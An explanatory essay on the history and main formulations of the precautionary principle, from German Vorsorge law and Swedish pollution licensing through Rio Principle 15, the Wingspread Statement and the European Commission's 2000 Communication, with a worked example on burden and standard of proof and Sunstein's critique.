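# The precautionary principle: its origins, its main formulations, and which of them AI debates invoke

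## Where did the precautionary principle come from?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules on whether and how to act against a possible serious harm while the evidence for that harm is incomplete. Lawmakers first developed it to deal with pollution, and versions of it are now part of German, European Union and international environmental law.

The incomplete evidence in this definition is what economists call uncertainty, which they have distinguished from risk since Frank Knight's work of the 1920s. With risk, someone can calculate how probable an accident is, so an insurer can price a policy against it and a regulator can compare the cost of further prevention with the accidents it would avert. With uncertainty, nobody can do this reliably, because science does not yet know the size, causes or effects of the danger. Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports the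 economist Christian Gollier's formula that precaution is to uncertainty what prevention is to risk.

German lawyers drew a similar distinction between Gefahrenabwehr and Vorsorge. Gefahrenabwehr, the warding off of danger, is the older task, and it requires the state to act once damage is sufficiently probable. Vorsorge, which means foresight or taking care, starts earlier, when there is only a suspicion of danger. If sulphur dioxide from a power station reaches nearby houses in concentrations that will probably make people ill, an order to cut emissions is Gefahrenabwehr. Suppose instead that the concentrations near the houses are harmless, but the gas may combine with smoke from other chimneys and damage forests far downwind. If foresters cannot yet say why the trees are dying, an order to fit a filter is Vorsorge.

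The line between the two is less firm than it looks in the example. Marburger (1981) points out that the legal concept of danger covers both the probability of damage and its possible extent, so in exceptional cases even a remote possibility of damage counts as a danger. German writers also place merely improbable or far-off harms under Vorsorge. Cousy objects that a low probability is still a probability, and that precaution in the economists' sense begins only where knowledge is lacking. The German concept is also wider than Knight's uncertainty in another way. In *Precautionary principle* (2021), the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) counts the sparing use of water, soil and air for later generations as a second dimension of the principle, alongside action under incomplete knowledge.

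### The programme, the statute and the chimneys

West Germany's federal government adopted its first full environmental programme on 29 September 1971, and von Koller (2021) credits it with setting the direction for later ones. In the introduction to the text the government sent to parliament that October (Bundesregierung, 1971), the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote that environmental protection must not only react to damage already done but also use "Vorsorge und Planung" (foresight and planning) to prevent it. The government also wrote that nature's capacity to absorb pollution should never be completely used up, and gave Vorsorge for future generations as its reason.

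Cousy writes that in 1971 the government already considered the Vorsorgeprinzip, or precautionary principle, fundamental to its policy. Its programme from that year provides better evidence that it held the idea than that it used the name. The programme has a chapter on the Verursacherprinzip, the rule that the polluter pays, but none on a Vorsorgeprinzip. The ten theses that summarise the programme name only the polluter-pays rule.

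Vorsorge became a legal duty with the Federal Immission Control Act, in force from 1 April 1974. (An immission is pollution at the place it reaches, rather than at its source.) Section 5 requires operators of plants that need a permit to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment. The government's 1976 environmental report gave the formulation that German lawyers quote most. It said that environmental policy does not end with warding off threatening dangers and repairing damage, and that a policy of Vorsorge also requires people to protect the natural foundations of life and use them with care. The Bundesregierung (1978) repeated this almost word for word in its first report on air pollution and noise, now under the heading "Vorsorgeprinzip" and as the first of three principles, ahead of polluter pays and cooperation.

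That formulation calls for care with nature whether or not anyone disputes the science, and it does not mention scientific proof. This may be why one German commentator, whom later writers cite, found at least eleven meanings in the principle.

The principle's practical requirements were more definite, and mostly a matter of engineering. In the 1978 report, the Bundesregierung lists emission limits based on the "Stand der Technik", the state of the art in abatement equipment, among its Vorsorge measures. Officials can set such limits by what the best current filters achieve, without first establishing the concentration at which a pollutant starts to do harm. Regulators began with power stations and large factories, then moved on to the furnaces of small firms and households. They also cut the lead in petrol and the sulphur in heating oil and diesel.

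The policy also relied on planning, which the government expected to become far more important. The federal states could draw up clean-air plans for heavily polluted areas. The government considered costs throughout, choosing its priorities partly by technical and economic feasibility. It accepted that requirements in the most polluted areas might have to be relaxed temporarily, but never at the expense of human health.

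The principle took on a larger role in the early 1980s, when many Germans feared that acid rain was killing the country's conifer forests. According to Jordan and O'Riordan's *The Precautionary Principle in Contemporary Environmental Policy and Politics*, the government used the Vorsorgeprinzip to justify vigorous measures against acid rain and North Sea pollution. Here too, Vorsorge meant fitting the best available abatement technology at the source. In February 1984 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, asked for an overall plan to cut emissions drastically and in stages. The government replied in September 1986 with *Leitlinien Umweltvorsorge* (Bundesregierung 1986), guidelines on avoiding and reducing pollutants. After imposing standards on its own industry, the government pressed for the same standards across the European Community. Jordan and O'Riordan attribute this to fear of a competitive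 disadvantage rather than enlightened environmentalism.

They also argue that Germany welcomed the principle because it seemed to legitimise greener forms of growth. Strict standards would push firms to develop clean technology, and the German economy already relied on exporting high-technology goods. By the early 1990s, the clean-technology sector employed 320,000 people, according to an OECD figure they cite. The same ideas were less popular in Britain, where officials preferred to use long pipes and tall chimneys so that the sea and air would dilute the waste.

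The German documents mostly support this account. In 1971 the government promised that neither technical progress nor economic growth would have to suffer. But support depended on the state of the economy. According to the 1978 report by the Bundesregierung, critics accused environmental policy after the oil crisis of holding back the recovery, and the affected industries wanted economic considerations to carry more weight. Jordan and O'Riordan expect precaution to face much more difficulty where it limits growth, for instance by keeping a genetically engineered crop off the market. The acid rain policy did not test that expectation, because power stations fitted with filters could keep producing electricity.

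### Kalkar and the residual risk

Nuclear law was a harder case because no equipment could eliminate the chance of a catastrophe. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, authorities may license a reactor only if the applicant has taken the Vorsorge against damage that is necessary given the state of science and technology. On 18 December 1972, they granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, a type of reactor that produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked and lost in the first court. The appeal court's judges thought that parliament itself should have set more concrete criteria for breeders because of what plutonium could mean for public safety and citizens' rights, and they referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

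In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), decided on 8 August, the Federal Constitutional Court held that section 7 was compatible with the constitution even though it left so much to the licensing authorities. The judges agreed that only the legislature may make a decision as far-reaching as permitting nuclear energy, but found that the legislature had made that decision, for breeder reactors too, when it passed the Act.

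They saw the open wording as an advantage. Fixed safety figures go out of date, while a reference to current knowledge makes the authorities keep up with it. The judges distinguished three yardsticks that a legislature can choose:

- Generally recognised technical rules, where it is enough to find out what most practising engineers accept. These lag behind new technology.
- The state of the art, which needs no such general recognition. The limits on chimneys followed this yardstick.
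- Existing scientific knowledge, which goes a step further and which the Atomic Energy Act uses.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that the Act does not permit any residual damage, but that an authority may grant a licence even if it cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and it must be even lower when the consequences would be more serious. The court also held that the legislature must revisit the matter and act if the feared dangers later become somewhat probable.

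*A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012) treats the Kalkar ruling as the framework of German constitutional law on risk. On this reading, the state must prevent unacceptable risks, but citizens must tolerate inescapable residual ones because the freedoms of research, profession and property also protect risky activities. The court still followed this framework in 2010, in a case about experiments at the physics laboratory CERN. The standard is severe, since a disaster of "apocalyptic magnitude" must be completely ruled out by current knowledge. But because the standard is relative to current knowledge, the ruling contradicts descriptions of the German principle as a demand for zero risk.

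### Rival claims to priority

Several authors look for the origin before 1971. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), citing the political scientist Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, report that the principle grew out of a German socio-legal tradition of the 1930s, "the heyday of democratic socialism", built around good household management. This is difficult to accept as stated, because Hitler came to power in January 1933 and banned the Social Democrats within months, and the passage names no law or document from the decade. O'Riordan's later chapter with Jordan places the origin in the 1970s, a time of social democratic planning, which fits the statutes much better. The household sense of the word *Vorsorge* may well be older than the legal rule.

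Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* cites a 13th-century Jewish aphorism on the physician who prevents sickness and the 17th-century doctor Thomas Sydenham's maxim of doing no harm. Both are early expressions of the sentiment, but Aronson traces the Vorsorgeprinzip (precautionary principle) itself to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. The 1960s date is doubtful because, although technical instructions on air quality existed from 1964, the German federal government credited the 1974 Act with making Vorsorge (precaution) a binding aim.

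Sweden has the strongest rival claim to the principle's origin. *The Precautionary Principle in Sweden* (Michanek, 2007) reports that from 1941 Swedish factories needed a licence to discharge any significant amount of waste water. The Environmental Protection Act of 1969 extended control to almost every kind of pollution and nuisance. In the bill, the government explained that uncertainty about a substance "shall not strike against the public" but should fall on whoever emits it.

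Under the Act, the authorities or the neighbours first had to produce at least some scientific material showing a "well-founded reason to assume" that the substance was dangerous. The burden of proof then passed to the operator, who had to show that there was no risk of harm and would lose if the evidence did not settle the question. Neither the legislators nor the courts ever made clear how strong the operator's evidence had to be.

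An operator who failed to show this could still continue if there were strong enough reasons to allow the activity. The metal works at Rönnskär, on the Baltic coast, released more than half of Sweden's discharges of certain pollutants. Several years of monitoring had found no severe effects on marine life nearby. But because the burden of proof was on the operator, the national licensing board concluded that the pollution was likely to cause significant damage, which met the condition for a ban. The decision then went to the government, which in 1975 let the works continue for the sake of trade and employment across northern Sweden. The permit conditions grew stricter over time.

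Sweden was first to adopt the substance of the principle. Its Act came two years before the German programme and included a rule about evidence that the German formulation of 1976 lacks. But Michanek notes that Swedish legal texts did not use the expression "precautionary principle" before 1998, so the name must have come from elsewhere. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency traces it to "German legislation in 1976". The country is right, but the words the agency quotes come from the German government's environmental report, not from legislation, and the statutory duty dates from 1974.

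### The North Sea declarations

Aronson dates the first references to precautionary measures or a precautionary approach in English-language documents to 1982. In 1988, the environmental policy scholar Konrad von Moltke explained the German concept, Vorsorge, to English readers. Drawing on his account, Jordan and O'Riordan write that Vorsorge covers good husbandry and best practice "even in the absence of risk". Little of this broad German meaning survived in the diplomatic texts, which concentrated on cases where proof was lacking.

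According to the Caribbean Environment Programme, states had understood the earlier law on dumping at sea to mean that the ocean could absorb only a finite amount of waste, but that they could keep discharging it unless someone produced evidence of harm. Conclusive evidence seldom existed, and by the time anyone could measure an effect, the waste might already have exceeded what the ocean could absorb.

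The states around the North Sea moved away from this rule in stages. In Bremen in 1984, their ministers agreed on "timely preventive measures" (North Sea Conference, *Declaration of the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea*, 1984). When they met again in London in November 1987, they accepted that "a precautionary approach is necessary" against the most dangerous substances, and that it "may require action" before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" has established a causal link (North Sea Conference, *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea*, 1987, para. VII). In a less tentative passage, which the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999) reprints beside this one, they accepted the principle of safeguarding the sea's ecosystem by reducing polluting emissions.

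The North Sea Conference's *Hague Declaration* (1990) dropped the hedges of paragraph VII. In it the ministers undertook to "continue to apply the precautionary principle", which implied that they already applied it. The "approach" had become a "principle", and "may require action" had become a commitment "to take action". The clause on evidence changed most. In paragraph VII the ministers were prepared to act before the proof was absolutely clear, which suggests that the proof would be nearly complete. In The Hague they promised to act even if they had "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link" between a discharge and any damage.

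The Hague commitment still required some evidence. It covered substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to accumulate in living things, and chemists can establish those properties in advance. Only the link between a particular discharge and a particular injury could remain unproven. The Rio Declaration of 1992 lists no such properties and refers instead to any threat of "serious or irreversible damage".

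## What do the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement and the European Commission's Communication say?

A precautionary rule has to specify five things: which harms trigger it, how much evidence of them is enough, what action it requires, whether cost matters, and who has to prove what. The Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement and the European Commission's Communication differ on these points, and each leaves at least one unspecified. Ten years before Rio, the UN General Assembly had adopted a much stricter rule.

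### The World Charter for Nature

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *World Charter for Nature* on 28 October 1982, with 111 votes in favour, 18 abstentions and only the United States against. Paragraph 11 sets out three levels of harm. People must avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Activities likely to pose a "significant risk" must first be examined exhaustively, and their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If an activity may disturb nature, planners must assess the consequences and minimize adverse effects.

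The rule on significant risks ends with the strictest clause: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Proponents may therefore weigh benefits against damage only once they fully understand the damage. Scientists seldom fully understand the effects of a large dam or a new pesticide, so a government that took the clause literally would have to stop most such projects.

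No government had to take the wording literally, because a General Assembly resolution of this sort does not bind states. The paragraph also says "should not proceed", although it mostly uses "shall".

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the World Charter for Nature as the first international recognition of the principle, while Wirth (1995), in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, credits Rio with the first global codification of a precautionary approach. They may disagree because the Charter contains the idea but not the phrase "precautionary principle", and Rio was the first global text to name it.

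### Principle 15, clause by clause

Representatives of more than 170 governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) at the UN Conference on Environment and Development, or Earth Summit, held in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 14 June 1992. The declaration is a non-binding list of 27 principles. Under Principle 15, states shall apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

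Principle 15 applies to damage that is either serious or irreversible. It covers heavy pollution of a river that would recover within ten years, and also the extinction of an obscure beetle, even if few people would call that loss serious. It does not cover minor, repairable damage, or harm to human health that comes without damage to the environment. Principle 15 does not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, so a government that finds the evidence thin can still deny that there is one.

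A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one would give the same protection. Suppose a factory could halve its discharge either by fitting a filter for €1 million or by closing a production line for €50 million. The filter is the cost-effective choice. Principle 15 does not require a cost-benefit analysis, which would assess whether halving the discharge is worth €1 million. The words "according to their capabilities" also allow states with less money and expertise to do less.

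The main clause is a double negative that rules out one excuse for delay but does not require any action. If biologists warn a fisheries ministry that a fish stock may collapse permanently, the ministry cannot use their uncertainty as a reason to wait. It can still delay because the fishing villages have no other income, or because it needs the money for hospitals. The governments at Rio also did not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

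Most of this wording was older than the summit. Wirth prints the earlier versions:

- At Bergen in May 1990, ministers from Europe and North America refused to let uncertainty postpone "measures", with no condition about cost.
- In July 1990 the seven large industrial countries that met in Houston limited the same idea to irreversible damage and to actions "justified in their own right".
- At the Second World Climate Conference that November, ministers returned to the Bergen sentence and inserted "cost-effective".

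The developing countries then brought the qualified version into the Rio talks. In the United Nations' draft *Rio de Janeiro Charter/Declaration on Environment and Development* of 19 March 1992, China and the Group of 77 proposed a sentence almost identical to the final one, including "cost-effective". They also added "in accordance with their capabilities". Wirth found no such phrase in any of the earlier models and suspected that it came from the summit's emphasis on equity between rich and poor countries, and the March draft supports that suspicion.

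Chee (2012), who observed the talks, writes in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that developing countries feared environmental rules would become a new condition on trade and aid. They agreed among themselves on a common text, which became the basis for the negotiations. By Chee's count, 20 of the 27 principles go back to their proposals.

Wirth considers Principle 15 less forward-looking than many of its predecessors, and the comparison with Bergen supports this. Courts have still used it. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, Pakistan's Supreme Court quoted it in 1994 in a case about electromagnetic fields. The judges thought it reasonable to take preventive measures immediately, although there was no conclusive finding about the fields' effect on human life.

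### "Approach" or "principle"

The ministers of the North Sea states had moved from "approach" in 1987 to "principle" in 1990, but the Rio Declaration of 1992 returned to "approach". The United Nations' *Adoption of the Report of the Working Group* (1992) reproduces the drafts that delegations submitted that March. The European Economic Community and Australia headed their clauses "Precautionary principle", while the United States, Canada and four Nordic countries wrote of "precautionary and preventive approaches".

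One reason for preferring "approach", according to Wirth, is that people in Britain and some other jurisdictions took certain formulations of the "principle" to reject scientific analysis, while an "approach" was explicitly grounded in science. There was probably a legal reason too, since a principle sounds more like something a court might one day enforce than an approach does. Wirth quotes the lawyer Peter Sand, who observed that governments had grown wary of non-binding declarations because these tend to become more binding over time and "come back to haunt their authors".

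Nobody can tell from the drafts who made the final choice. A group of seven industrialised and seven developing countries completed the text in private with Tommy Koh, the Singaporean chairman of the preparatory talks, and the summit adopted it unchanged. Chee adds that the United States and the Nordic countries wanted to include preventive measures as well, but the other delegations did not support this.

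The American objection was narrower than the country's later reputation suggests. In their own draft, the Americans accepted that uncertainty should not be "a reason in itself" for postponing "effective measures". This wording is weaker than the final text, since "in itself" would let a government count uncertainty as one reason among several. But the Americans did not ask for a cost test or a threshold of serious damage. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) lists the formal reservations that the United States recorded at the end of the summit, and none concerns Principle 15. They concern the right to development, the special responsibility of rich countries, trade measures and peoples under occupation.

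On this evidence, the United States resisted the principle's name and the legal weight that might come with it. LaFranchi reports in *Surveying the Precautionary Principle's Ongoing Global Development* that the country remained adamantly opposed to introducing the principle at home while courts in Australia, Canada and India were basing decisions on it.

### The Wingspread Statement

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), a North American non-profit, convened a meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The declaration in IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is dated 23 to 25 January. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* lists 32 participants, many of whom were academics or worked for environmental groups such as Greenpeace. A steelworkers' union representative, a farmer, a Massachusetts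 legislator and an official of the Swedish chemicals inspectorate also attended. So did Konrad von Moltke, who had explained Vorsorge to English readers ten years earlier. The list includes nobody from a manufacturing company.

The participants signed as individuals, and SEHN notes that it gives their affiliations only to identify them. Their statement has no legal force.

The Wingspread participants objected to the usual method of regulation, risk assessment, in which officials estimate how likely and how large a harm is, then decide how much of it to tolerate. They believed that the resulting rules had failed to protect people and the environment, and that the damage was serious enough to call for new principles. They demanded that corporations, communities and scientists, as well as governments, take a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". They used both "approach" and "principle",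 apparently without intending a distinction.

The central sentence of the Wingspread Statement applies whenever an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and a threat to human health is enough on its own. People should then take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is weaker because it only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures. The word "some" implies that other links in the causal chain are established, so the statement does not clearly cover a fear with no evidence behind it. The participants did not mention costs.

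The Wingspread Statement places the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It does not specify what the proponent has to prove, which might be that the activity is harmless, that the harm is tolerable, or that the benefits are larger. It also leaves open what happens if the proponent fails, since the "precautionary measures" it calls for could be a ban, a warning label or a monitoring programme. The World Charter for Nature states that the activity should not proceed.

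The Wingspread Statement also requires the process of applying the principle to be "open, informed and democratic", to include the people whom the activity may affect, and to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Suppose a firm wants to clean metal parts with a chlorinated solvent. Officials who rely on risk assessment would ask how much solvent the workers and the nearby river can tolerate. Under the Wingspread rule, they would also have to ask whether soap and water would work, and whether the parts need cleaning at all. Costs could enter at this step, since officials who compare alternatives will probably compare their prices.

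Some advocates thought that the statement did not go far enough. In *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, Howard points out that scientists rarely establish causes fully in environmental matters, and that waiting for them to do so almost always means acting too late. Howard found three tenets in the statement and added five. One would make precaution the default in all technological decisions. Others would have regulators judge whole classes of chemicals at once, as in the proposals to ban most industrial uses of chlorine. Supporters of that ban lacked data on most individual chlorinated substances, but argued that the general behaviour of the class was known well enough. None of these additions is in the statement, so critics who attribute them to Wingspread are describing the views of advocates who wanted to go further.

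### The Commission's Communication

The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed a version of the precautionary principle that officials could apply and defend in court. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 had obliged the Community to base its environmental policy on the principle without defining it. Two disputes about food had made the lack of a definition awkward.

In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can contract from infected beef. Scientists had not yet settled how great the danger to people was. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in May 1998, ruling that when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, European institutions may protect the public "without having to wait" for the risk to become fully apparent.

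The other was a trade dispute. The Community refused to import meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Community lost in 1998 because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. But the WTO's Appellate Body also found that a risk assessment need not be quantitative and that governments commonly act from prudence where a threat to health is irreversible. The Commission later quoted these findings with approval. The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health already leaves some room for precaution, since Article 5.7 allows a government with insufficient evidence to adopt provisional measures, as long as it seeks more information and reviews them within a reasonable time.

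The ruling left the Community open to the suspicion that it used precaution to keep out foreign goods. In April 1999 the governments of the member states asked for "clear and effective guidelines", and the Commission published the Communication on 2 February 2000. One of its four stated aims was to prevent the use of the principle as "a disguised form of protectionism". The Commission described the text as general guidance that does not change the treaty or any other law.

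Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and then obtain a scientific evaluation, "as complete as possible", that also describes the remaining uncertainty. The evaluators try to establish what the hazard is, how the harm varies with the dose, how many people or ecosystems are exposed, and how likely and severe the harm would be. The precautionary principle applies only if they cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty but there are still reasonable grounds for concern. Officials do not need proof of cause and effect, and they should consider a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

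The decision whether to act is then an "eminently political" one, because it depends on how much risk the society finds acceptable. Doing nothing can be a proper answer. So can paying for research or warning the public. If the authorities do adopt measures, the European Commission sets six conditions:

- The measures are proportional to the chosen level of protection.
- They do not discriminate between comparable situations, for example by the geographical origin of a product.
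- They are consistent with earlier measures in similar areas where the data are complete.
- The authorities have examined the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- The authorities review the measures as the science develops.
- The measures can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

These conditions are less restrictive than they look. Measures must be proportional to the level of protection the Community has chosen, so a very high level can justify very strict measures. The examination of costs includes an economic analysis where feasible, but also covers public acceptability, and protecting health outweighs economic considerations. Provisional measures have no fixed end date and last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society.

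The Commission said that measures "must not aim at zero risk", which rarely exists. It said officials should look for less restrictive options that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure, but added that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.

Section 6.4 of the Communication deals with the burden of proof. European law already required prior approval for medicines, pesticides and food additives, so a company could not sell such a product until an authority had accepted the evidence for its safety. The law treats these substances as hazardous "until proven otherwise", and businesses have to do the scientific work. While the risk to human health remains too uncertain to evaluate, the authorities may permit the substance only for tests.

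Most other products have no such procedure, and consumers, citizens or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to shift the burden to the producer, manufacturer or importer in particular cases, but not as a general principle. This is the sharpest difference from Wingspread, which placed the burden on the proponent of any activity that raised a threat of harm. It is somewhat unclear what shifts, because the European Commission's press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), equates "responsibility" for producing evidence with "the burden of proof". But a company could have to pay for studies without automatically losing if they prove inconclusive.

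None of the four texts specifies how strong a proponent's evidence must be, beyond phrases such as "sufficient certainty". The comparison below covers the five points and uses the Charter's rule on significant risks to represent the Charter.

| Text | Harm | Evidence | Response | Costs | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Significant risk to nature | The risk is likely | Examine first; do not proceed if effects are not fully understood | Benefits must outweigh damage | On the proponent |
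| Rio Principle 15, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason for delay | Covers only cost-effective measures | Not assigned |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Take precautionary measures and study alternatives | Not mentioned | On the proponent |
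| Commission's Communication, 2000 | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | A political decision, which may be to do nothing | Examined with benefits; health has priority | On the producer under prior approval, otherwise case by case |

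## How do weak and strong versions differ, and what does shifting the burden of proof change?

Commentators usually call the Rio Declaration a weak version of the precautionary principle and the Wingspread Statement a strong one. Under a weak version, lack of full certainty does not justify delaying protective measures, but officials may still weigh the costs. A strong version requires protective measures under uncertainty, and often puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Each label covers several separate choices, and a rule can be strict on one and lenient on another.

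### Four dimensions and four versions

In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin compared nineteen formulations and proposed that most of them share one structure: if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, some kind of action is mandatory. The formulations vary in how bad the threat must be, how much evidence for it is enough, what action follows, and how binding the command is. A lawmaker can therefore make a rule stricter by changing any of these four elements. Between 1987 and 1990 the North Sea ministers changed two of them, requiring less evidence and making the command more binding.

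Precautionary rules can be strict on several dimensions, which makes their overall strictness hard to compare. Suppose one country requires a warning label on any food additive that might cause a rash, while another bans any reactor design that engineers have shown could melt down. The labelling rule applies to smaller harms and requires weaker evidence, but the reactor rule imposes a much harsher restriction. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) concludes that it makes little sense to place precautionary principles on a scale of strength. That goes too far, because rules that differ on only one dimension are easy to rank. For example, ministers weakened the Bergen sentence in November 1990 when they inserted "cost-effective" into it.

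The American lawyer Richard Stewart sorted the versions by what regulators have to do. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets out Stewart's four types:

- **Non-preclusion.** Lack of scientific certainty must not prevent regulation of activities that pose a risk of substantial harm. Rio's Principle 15 belongs here, and so does the North Sea declaration of 1987.
- **Margin of safety.** Regulators limit an activity to below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects. The US Clean Air Act, for instance, requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".
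- **Best available technology.** Operators must use the best technology available if their activity might cause substantial harm, unless they show that it presents no appreciable risk. The German limits on emissions from power stations came close to this.
- **Prohibitory.** Regulators ban the activity unless its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk. The World Charter for Nature comes closest among the international texts, with its clause on effects that nobody fully understands. A conference of the campaign group Seas at Risk was blunter: if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop the activity.

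The Wingspread Statement fits none of these types neatly. It goes beyond non-preclusion by calling for measures, but it does not specify which ones. The European Commission's Communication spans the scale, since it allows both inaction and prior approval.

Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects the versions that require technology controls or bans, arguing that uncertainty in itself does not justify precaution. He holds that regulators should still consider people's aversion to large harms and what they could learn by waiting.

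The word "strong" also means different things to the principle's critics and its defenders. Sunstein takes it to demand strict regulation of any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a presumption that serious threats should be regulated, perhaps only with a warning label, unless a company shows that the risk is acceptable. Sachs declines to adopt the Wingspread wording because it omits "serious". Some of Sunstein's criticisms therefore do not apply to the rule Sachs defends.

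### Who produces the evidence, who loses, and how much is enough

Shifting the burden of proof can mean any of three changes. Sachs separates the burden of production, the duty to research the risks and hand over the results, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the authority that a product meets the legal standard. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawmakers must also choose a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be.

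Before Congress amended it in 2016, the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put nearly all the burden of proof on the government. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. It needed substantial information about the risks even to order a company to run tests, and each order took two to ten years. Manufacturers were often better off not researching their chemicals, since they might find a hazard and expose themselves to lawsuits. Sachs reports that by 2011 basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce, and that the EPA had restricted five. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the costs and benefits of milder measures.

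Under the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, companies must submit basic toxicity data for any chemical they make or import in volumes of ten tons or more. This requirement shifts the burden of production, but lawmakers need a further rule for what happens if the data are ambiguous. For new medicines, American law places both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on the manufacturer.

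According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a proponent who bears the burden of proof has to prove safety only up to some threshold. Critics sometimes assume that the proponent would have to prove it with absolute certainty, which the article calls a misconception. Sachs leaves the threshold to legislators, who might demand proof of "no substantial risk" or proof that the benefits exceed the risks. The second option would keep a cost-benefit test but require the company to pass it.

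The burden can also be split. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that would require those who want to regulate an activity to offer some evidence of possible serious or irreversible harm, and the activity's proponents to supply information to win approval. Sweden's Act of 1969 was similar in that neighbours or officials first had to show a reason for suspicion.

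Any rule of this kind favours one sort of mistake over another. Regulators can restrict something harmless (a false positive) or allow something dangerous (a false negative). Sachs argues that the old American statute guarded against false positives, and that strong versions guard against false negatives. Permissionless innovation, the view that new technologies should be legal until someone shows serious harm, sets the same default as the American statute.

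### A worked example

Suppose each use of a new technology brings a benefit of 10 and carries an unknown chance of a harm of 1,000. The expected harm equals the benefit if that chance is 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. The technology's developers run 100 independent trials, and none of them causes harm.

If the chance of harm were 3%, 100 trials in a row without harm would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound at about 3%. The true chance could be zero, in which case each use gains 10, or it could be close to 3%, in which case each use loses almost 20 on average. Because the trials have shown neither safety nor danger, the technology stays off the market if the burden of proof is on the developers and goes on sale if it is on the regulator.

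The standard of proof matters just as much, because a legislature that shifts the burden but sets a low standard may change very little. To show at 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, the developers need 299 clean trials, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. At 99% confidence they need 459. At 50% confidence 69 would be enough, so they would already have met their burden.

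A high standard of proof is also hard for regulators to meet. Suppose the regulator has to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of harm is above 1%. Three harms in 100 trials would not be enough, because a technology with exactly a 1% chance of harm, the break-even point, would cause three or more about 8% of the time. The regulator would need four. By then the harm would total 4,000, against benefits of 1,000.

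Officials can also allow a technology with a safeguard, rather than ban it or leave it unrestricted. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 per use and halves the chance of harm. It is worth adding if the chance of harm without it is above 0.4%, and it makes the technology worth using up to a chance of 1.6%. If the technology turns out to be harmless, the safeguard wastes 2 per use, but if the chance is 3%, it saves a net 13. A weak version of the principle lets officials require the safeguard but doesn't oblige them to, and they may not reject it merely because nobody has proved the danger. They could also ask for more trials first, as Stewart's point about the value of information suggests.

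All of this assumes that people can survive a failed trial and learn from it. If one failure could destroy a whole society, the tolerable chance of failure would be far below 1%, and the number of trials needed would be impractically large. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

### Sunstein's dilemma

Sunstein argues that the principle is either trivial or useless. Weak versions are a truism, because people buckle their seatbelts without proof that they will crash, and no rational society demands unambiguous evidence of harm before it regulates. Strong versions give no guidance, because they forbid every option, including regulation.

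Regulation can create new risks or take away benefits that would have saved lives. A ban on nuclear power prevents meltdowns but will probably increase the use of coal, which adds to global warming. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that could have saved them.

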